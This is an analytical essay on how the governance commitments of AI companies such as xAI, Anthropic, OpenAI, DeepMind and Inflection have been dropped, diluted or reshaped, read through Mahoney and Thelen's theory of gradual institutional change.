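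xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation in May 2024, after about 14 months, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. xAI probably needed a two-thirds vote to make the change, since almost every state with a benefit corporation law had set that threshold by 2020, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). A founder who controls the company would have had little trouble winning that vote.

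Hardly anyone noticed for a year that xAI had given up its public benefit status. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen that form. The same month, Musk's lawyer described xAI as a public benefit company in court papers against OpenAI, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, eventually found the filings. According to the same summary, xAI never published its impact reports, and their absence might have alerted people earlier if anyone had been checking.

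xAI bought X, Musk's social network, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning the same person controlled the buyer and the seller. By the second merger, xAI had been an ordinary company for almost two years, so the merger itself removed no legal duty to the public.

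Joining SpaceX changed how xAI gets its money. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while its Connectivity business, mainly the Starlink satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion. Those earnings cover only part of the loss, and investors who want to finance xAI now have to buy into the whole of SpaceX on Musk's terms.

Musk's terms give SpaceX investors very little say. He had 85% of the voting power before the company listed in June 2026, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). Only the Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls their votes. A group of fund overseers complained in a letter that he could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026).

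xAI's original aim, to understand "the true nature of the universe", has survived these changes and is now part of SpaceX's mission statement.

### Moving to a friendlier state

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Musk's $55.8 billion pay package at Tesla. Neuralink, his brain implant company, moved from Delaware to Nevada within weeks, according to AP News' *Elon Musk's Neuralink moves legal home to Nevada* (2024). SpaceX left for Texas the same month. Whitehead attributes SpaceX's move to the pay ruling too, and notes that Texas has a business court friendly to directors.

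A higher court later overturned the ruling, but SpaceX was still a Texas company when it listed. This is a simple form of path dependence, because the move outlasted the ruling that prompted it. But nothing suggests that Musk was unable to leave Texas, since he had the votes to move the company back and no evident reason to do so.

States compete for incorporations because companies pay them fees and bring work to local lawyers. Only the board can propose a move, so a state that wants to attract companies has to please directors and whoever elects them. Whitehead says states now compete by offering directors stronger legal protection. Investors can respond by paying less for the shares, which somewhat limits how much protection a state can offer, but SpaceX still raised $75 billion as a Texas company.

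Delaware has also made it easier for companies to leave. A company moving its legal home abroad used to need the consent of every shareholder, including those without votes, but now needs only a majority of the voting stock, according to The National Law Review. A majority is also enough for a move to another American state. OpenAI would gain less from moving, because California would still oversee its charity.

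### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired several people from Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. It had in fact hired almost the whole team, including two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The fullest account is in the British Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

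Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection still owned it and could license it to others. In a separate agreement, Inflection and its shareholders accepted payment for waiving any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. The published decision leaves out the sums, but MSPowerUser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million.

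A Delaware company needs a shareholder vote to sell substantially all its assets. This kind of exit can avoid the vote because employees aren't assets the company can sell, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with the company. Investors who have lost the team may still sue, so a careful buyer pays them to waive their claims. Any public purpose in Inflection's charter would have stayed with Inflection, and Microsoft would have had no duty to follow it.

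Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because Microsoft already had a chatbot and didn't want the users or trademark of Pi, Inflection's chatbot. The CMA still treated the deal as a merger. It reasoned that a team's know-how is central to a business that develops AI models, and that hiring such a team could count as a merger even if the buyer got nothing else. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had few users and was not an important competitor.

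### DeepMind's contract with Google

Suleyman had been through a different kind of exit ten years earlier, when Google bought DeepMind, the London company he co-founded. Google paid $600 million in January 2014, according to Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*. In the year before the sale, the companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board. Hodson learned of the agreement from an anonymous source, and another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

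DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before they sold to Google, because the company had plenty of cash and could have turned the offer down. Afterwards Google owned every share and paid for DeepMind's losses, which reached £282 million in 2017. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, still had some influence because many researchers were loyal to him, and Google didn't want to lose them to Facebook.

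DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get a separate legal structure. Hassabis reportedly asked to make DeepMind a standalone company when Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, but executives thought AI was too important to let go. The founders also suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Verge Today.

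DeepMind's independence has since depended more on people than on documents. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Several engineers told Fortune that they fear the separation between DeepMind and its parent is breaking down, but a Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026).

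A commentary on LessWrong, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, claims that Google broke a condition of the 2014 sale of DeepMind when it agreed to let the US Department of War use its models, including for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't check this without the text of the sale agreement. Even if the claim is right, normally only the people who signed a contract can enforce it, and Google now owns DeepMind. Ben & Jerry's former directors faced much the same problem.

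### Who could have objected

Shareholders can sometimes challenge these exits in court. For instance, minority shareholders may sue over an unfair price when one person controls both sides of a merger. But getting them more money would not protect a public purpose, so the table covers only outsiders, meaning people and bodies with no shares in the company and no contract with it.

| Change | Who decided | Outsider with legal power to object |
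| --- | --- | --- |
| Google rejects a separate DeepMind, 2021 | Google | None apparent |
| xAI drops benefit status, 2024 | xAI's board and shareholders | None apparent |
| SpaceX moves to Texas, 2024 | SpaceX's board and shareholders | None apparent |
| Microsoft hires Inflection's team, 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection, its shareholders and the staff | Competition authorities, on competition only |
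| SpaceX buys xAI, 2026 | Musk, on both sides | Competition authorities, on competition only |
| OpenAI restructures, 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors | Two attorneys general, on the charity's purpose |

OpenAI was the only company where an outsider could object that the change would harm the company's mission. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority closely examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, but it would have cleared the deal just as readily if the team had abandoned a public purpose by moving.

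Founders of an ordinary company can create a body with the power to object to a change of legal form, as Anthropic's founders did with its trust. The directors the trust elects, as a majority of the board, can refuse to propose a conversion, a merger or a move to another state. They have much less power over an exit like Inflection's, because they could refuse to license the technology but couldn't stop the staff from taking jobs elsewhere.

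### Whether easy exit encourages founders to commit

Founders may be more willing to adopt a public benefit form if they know they can leave it. Suppose that 20 of 100 new AI companies would choose the form if leaving took two-thirds of the votes, and that 18 of them would still have it ten years later. If leaving took only a majority, 60 might choose it and 35 might still have it after ten years. The share of adopters that keep the form would fall from 90% to 58%, but almost twice as many companies would have a public purpose after ten years.

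Wilson Sonsini reports that the PBC form became more popular as Delaware lowered the barriers. That fits the argument that easier exit encouraged adoption but doesn't establish it, because the firm describes barriers to entry. Goodwin likewise says that shareholders' right to cash for their shares often deterred companies from converting, and that right applied only when a company became a PBC. Delaware made entry and exit easier in the same laws, so we can't tell from the overall growth how much each change contributed.

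New companies would provide a better test. A start-up that adopts the form on its first day has no existing shareholders to persuade, so the 2015 and 2020 laws made it easier for start-ups to leave the form but not to adopt it. If a larger share of them chose the form in Delaware after 2020, while the share stayed flat in states that kept the two-thirds rule, easy exit would be a plausible reason.

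Because companies can leave easily, benefit corporation status is also weaker evidence of a founder's commitment. xAI held the status for 14 months and then dropped it without paying anyone or telling the public, and a founder with no lasting commitment could have done the same. JD Supra explains that the majority rule is only a default, so committed founders can still write a two-thirds or 90% vote requirement into the charter. Investors and recruits can learn more about a company's intentions from such a clause than from its public benefit status.

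## How a structure can survive while its effect changes

A company that never converts, merges or moves to another state can still end up with very different governance. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give a similar example from politics, Britain's House of Lords, which was a chamber of hereditary aristocrats. The Labour Party wanted to abolish it from the party's founding in 1900 but never did. Liberal, Conservative and Labour governments instead cut the chamber's powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. A century after Labour's founding, the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

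Mahoney and Thelen think that scholars who look for lock-in and sudden breaks overlook a lot of change. No rule covers every situation, and the people who apply a rule often didn't write it. The political scientist Jack Knight expected gaps in coverage to close as rules became more formal, but Mahoney and Thelen expect them to stay open. Anthropic's charter has such a gap, because directors who must develop AI "responsibly" still have to decide how much risk that allows.

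### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change, which Thelen had described earlier with Wolfgang Streeck. Which kind is likely depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block changes and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules.

| Type | Old rules | New rules | Enforcement | Most likely when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
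| Displacement | Removed | Replace the old ones | Ends for the old rules | Vetoes are weak and the rules leave little freedom |
| Layering | Kept | Added alongside | Continues, but the additions can alter its results | Vetoes are strong and the rules leave little freedom |
| Drift | Kept but neglected | None | Fails to keep up with circumstances | Vetoes are strong and the rules leave much freedom |
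| Conversion | Kept | None | Serves a new purpose | Vetoes are weak and the rules leave much freedom |

Displacement can be slow, as in China, where markets gradually took over from state control. European conservatives who couldn't dismantle public pensions used layering, adding voluntary private ones in the hope that these would become more important. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party benefited from drift when it didn't reallocate parliamentary seats as voters moved from the countryside to the cities. New leaders converted the YMCA from a mainly religious organisation into a community one. A veto stops people from acting, so it is a poor defence against drift, which happens when they don't act.

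It is safer to classify a change by what happened to the rules than by the motives of the people involved. Mahoney and Thelen's "subversives", for example, want to replace an institution but follow its rules while they wait, so they can look like its supporters.

Some parts of a governance structure are also easier to change than others. Managers or directors can usually rewrite a company policy without the stockholder vote that a charter amendment needs. Changing the people in office takes only a decision by whoever appoints them, and a seat can stay empty without any decision.

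### Displacement: Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more capable models. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

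When Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, company policy underwent displacement, in which new rules replace old ones. The case fits Mahoney and Thelen's conditions because the pledge was fairly definite and the public, whom it was meant to protect, had no vote on it. Anthropic didn't need to amend its charter or replace anyone in office to make the change.

The same revision may also have converted the charter's purpose. Anthropic must still develop AI responsibly, but it once treated pausing as part of that duty and can now treat keeping up with rivals as part of it. In his review of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. The argument for this position is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to less careful rivals.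 But every company in a race can make that argument, and none of them will pause if they all follow it.

The case would not count as displacement if the old policy already let Anthropic continue when a rival was ahead, because the revision would then only have spelled out an existing exception. If Anthropic paused under the new policy while it was behind, the old commitment would still have had its effect even though its wording was gone.

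### Layering: the trust's fourth seat and the White House accord

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect most of Anthropic's directors is hard to remove, and because the number of seats is fixed, the rule leaves little room for interpretation. Under those conditions, Mahoney and Thelen would expect people who want a different result to add new rules rather than remove existing ones.

Anthropic's trust elects three of the company's seven directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who could break ties, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. But Anthropic added a rule that nobody can appoint or remove the fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. In DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried describes that committee as controlled by the founders.

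The condition on removal may matter as much as the one on appointment, because a director has less reason to fear displeasing the trust if it can't dismiss them alone. Fried says the changes before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how the company is governed. That seems right while the founders and the trust agree, but if they disagreed about releasing a dangerous model, the fourth director could decide the matter.

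To show that the added condition has no effect, we would need to see the committee approve candidates the founders opposed. Routine approvals would be weaker evidence, because the trust might nominate only people it expected the founders to accept.

The White House accord of September 2026 may be another case of layering. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it does not change their charters. The companies can adopt the controls as policy, hire the auditor and appoint directors to the committee, then reverse any of these decisions later.

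The accord adds something only if the companies do more than they did before. KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's nonprofit has had a safety committee since 2024. If the signatories simply count committees they already had, that part of the accord adds nothing. Knowing when they created the committees, and whether they gave them any new powers, would help settle this. The auditor's contract would show what the auditor can inspect and who receives the findings.

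### Drift: the trust's empty seats

In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. New funding gave the trust that right in November 2024, but its appointees became a majority only when it chose Narasimhan, according to Anthropic's announcement of the appointment. The trust therefore met the public deadline but did not use its right as soon as it could.

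Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was slow to appoint directors from the start. Zach Stein-Perlman's essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that the first appointment was due in autumn 2023 and that Anthropic had not yet said whether it had happened. Later, one of the board seats the trust fills was empty from May 2026 until at least early October, so the trust's appointees had no majority while the company was preparing new voting rights for its founders.

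The trust kept its rights under the charter during this time, and no company policy prevented it from using them. But the company had grown so much that an empty seat in 2026 could affect far larger decisions than one in 2023. The trustees also had a lot of freedom, since they could choose both whom to appoint and when. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift under these conditions.

However, an appointment can be slow without anyone neglecting it. A trust may need many months to find someone with the right experience and no conflict of interest, and a hasty choice could do more harm than a vacancy. Records of a continuous search, with candidates who declined or failed the checks, would be evidence against drift, as would evidence that a full board would have approved the same voting rights for the founders. Nothing public shows that anyone delayed an appointment on purpose.

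### Conversion: the same powers in different hands

The trustees have changed too. The first five were Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the heads of a think tank and three charitable organisations. According to Anthropic, the trustees have since added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. They also added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law and international affairs Anthropic emphasised. In July 2026 they added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve (The Next Web, *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008*, 2026).

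If the trust's original job was mainly AI safety, new trustees could have converted it into the body for good governance that Mowshowitz sees without changing its stated purpose. But only one of the first five trustees ran an organisation devoted to AI safety, so the shift is smaller than it seems from the new appointments alone. How the trustees handled a dispute over a risky model would be better evidence of a shift than their careers.

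Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where the possible conversion is more serious. Directors who sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's could use the Foundation's power over appointments to protect the business from outside interference instead of holding it to the mission. Stokel-Walker quotes the legal scholar Ellen Aprill saying that for these directors, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

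The two known exceptions to the overlap are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano joined about a month before the deadline OpenAI had agreed with California for adding another Foundation-only director. The timing suggests that the regulator's condition contributed to his appointment, though the Foundation might have appointed him anyway.

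The Foundation still formally has its power over the company's board. Apart from the promise to California, nothing in that power requires the two boards to have different members. Outsiders therefore have little power to block a sympathetic appointment, which fits Mahoney and Thelen's conditions for conversion.

Overlapping boards may not be a change, because the nonprofit's directors already controlled the business before the restructuring. To show conversion, we would need evidence that the directors now use their powers for a different purpose. If the Foundation replaced a company director over the chief executive's objections, or refused a profitable plan because of the mission, that would be strong evidence against conversion.

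Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is company policy, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether to release it, as Stokel-Walker explains. The safety committee can halt a release, but whether that power changes anything depends on how Altman expects the committee to respond.

### Telling an idle power from a deterrent

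If the safety committee has never halted a release, perhaps it never would, or perhaps nobody sends it a model it would reject. The threat of being overruled can also deter the people guarding a mission. Stein-Perlman argues that stockholders who could overrule Anthropic's trust might keep the trustees compliant without ever voting. He was writing about the rules before the listing, but his argument applies equally to the founders' new powers.

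A long record without a halt can still help distinguish an idle committee from one that deters. Suppose a committee could have halted any of a company's last 20 releases and halted none. An idle committee would always produce this record, and so would a committee that deters if the chief executive always predicted correctly what it would accept. But if he misjudged it one time in ten, the chance of 20 releases without a halt would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The record would then be about eight times as likely with an idle committee as with one that deters. After only five releases, it would be less than twice as likely.

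This calculation works only if outsiders learn about every halt. A committee that privately asks for another month of testing has used its power, but the public may see only a later release date.

Even when someone uses a power openly, people can disagree about how real it was. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's essay, one reader argued that OpenAI's board could have succeeded in removing Altman under slightly different circumstances, since prediction markets often put the chance of his quick return below 50%. Another replied that the odds might only reflect what traders didn't know, such as the strength of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The reply is correct about the odds, so judging the board's power requires evidence of what the participants themselves expected and did.

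| Public record | Result that suggests an idle power | Result that suggests a deterrent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans sent to the body, with later drafts | Plans go through unchanged | Managers revise or withdraw plans before a decision |
| Decisions made while a seat is empty | Much the same as with a full board | Managers take steps they had avoided |
| Minutes of earlier discussions | Nobody mentions the body | People drop an option because the body would object |
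| Negotiations over the body's rights | Nobody asks for a change | Someone offers concessions to weaken them |

Some of these records would be easy to publish. OpenAI already has to report each year on its progress towards its mission, and it could include how many releases the safety committee reviewed, changed or delayed. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and the dates when each of the trust's seats became available and when the trust filled it. Minutes are more sensitive, but either company could release them after a few years, once the products they discuss are out of date.

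Only the last row of the table has much public evidence so far. Before Anthropic listed, its founders gained a say over the trust's fourth director. People seldom limit a power that they think nobody will use, so this is some evidence that the founders took the trust's appointments seriously. The evidence is not strong, because a company preparing to list rewrites many of its rules at once, including some that nobody expects to matter.
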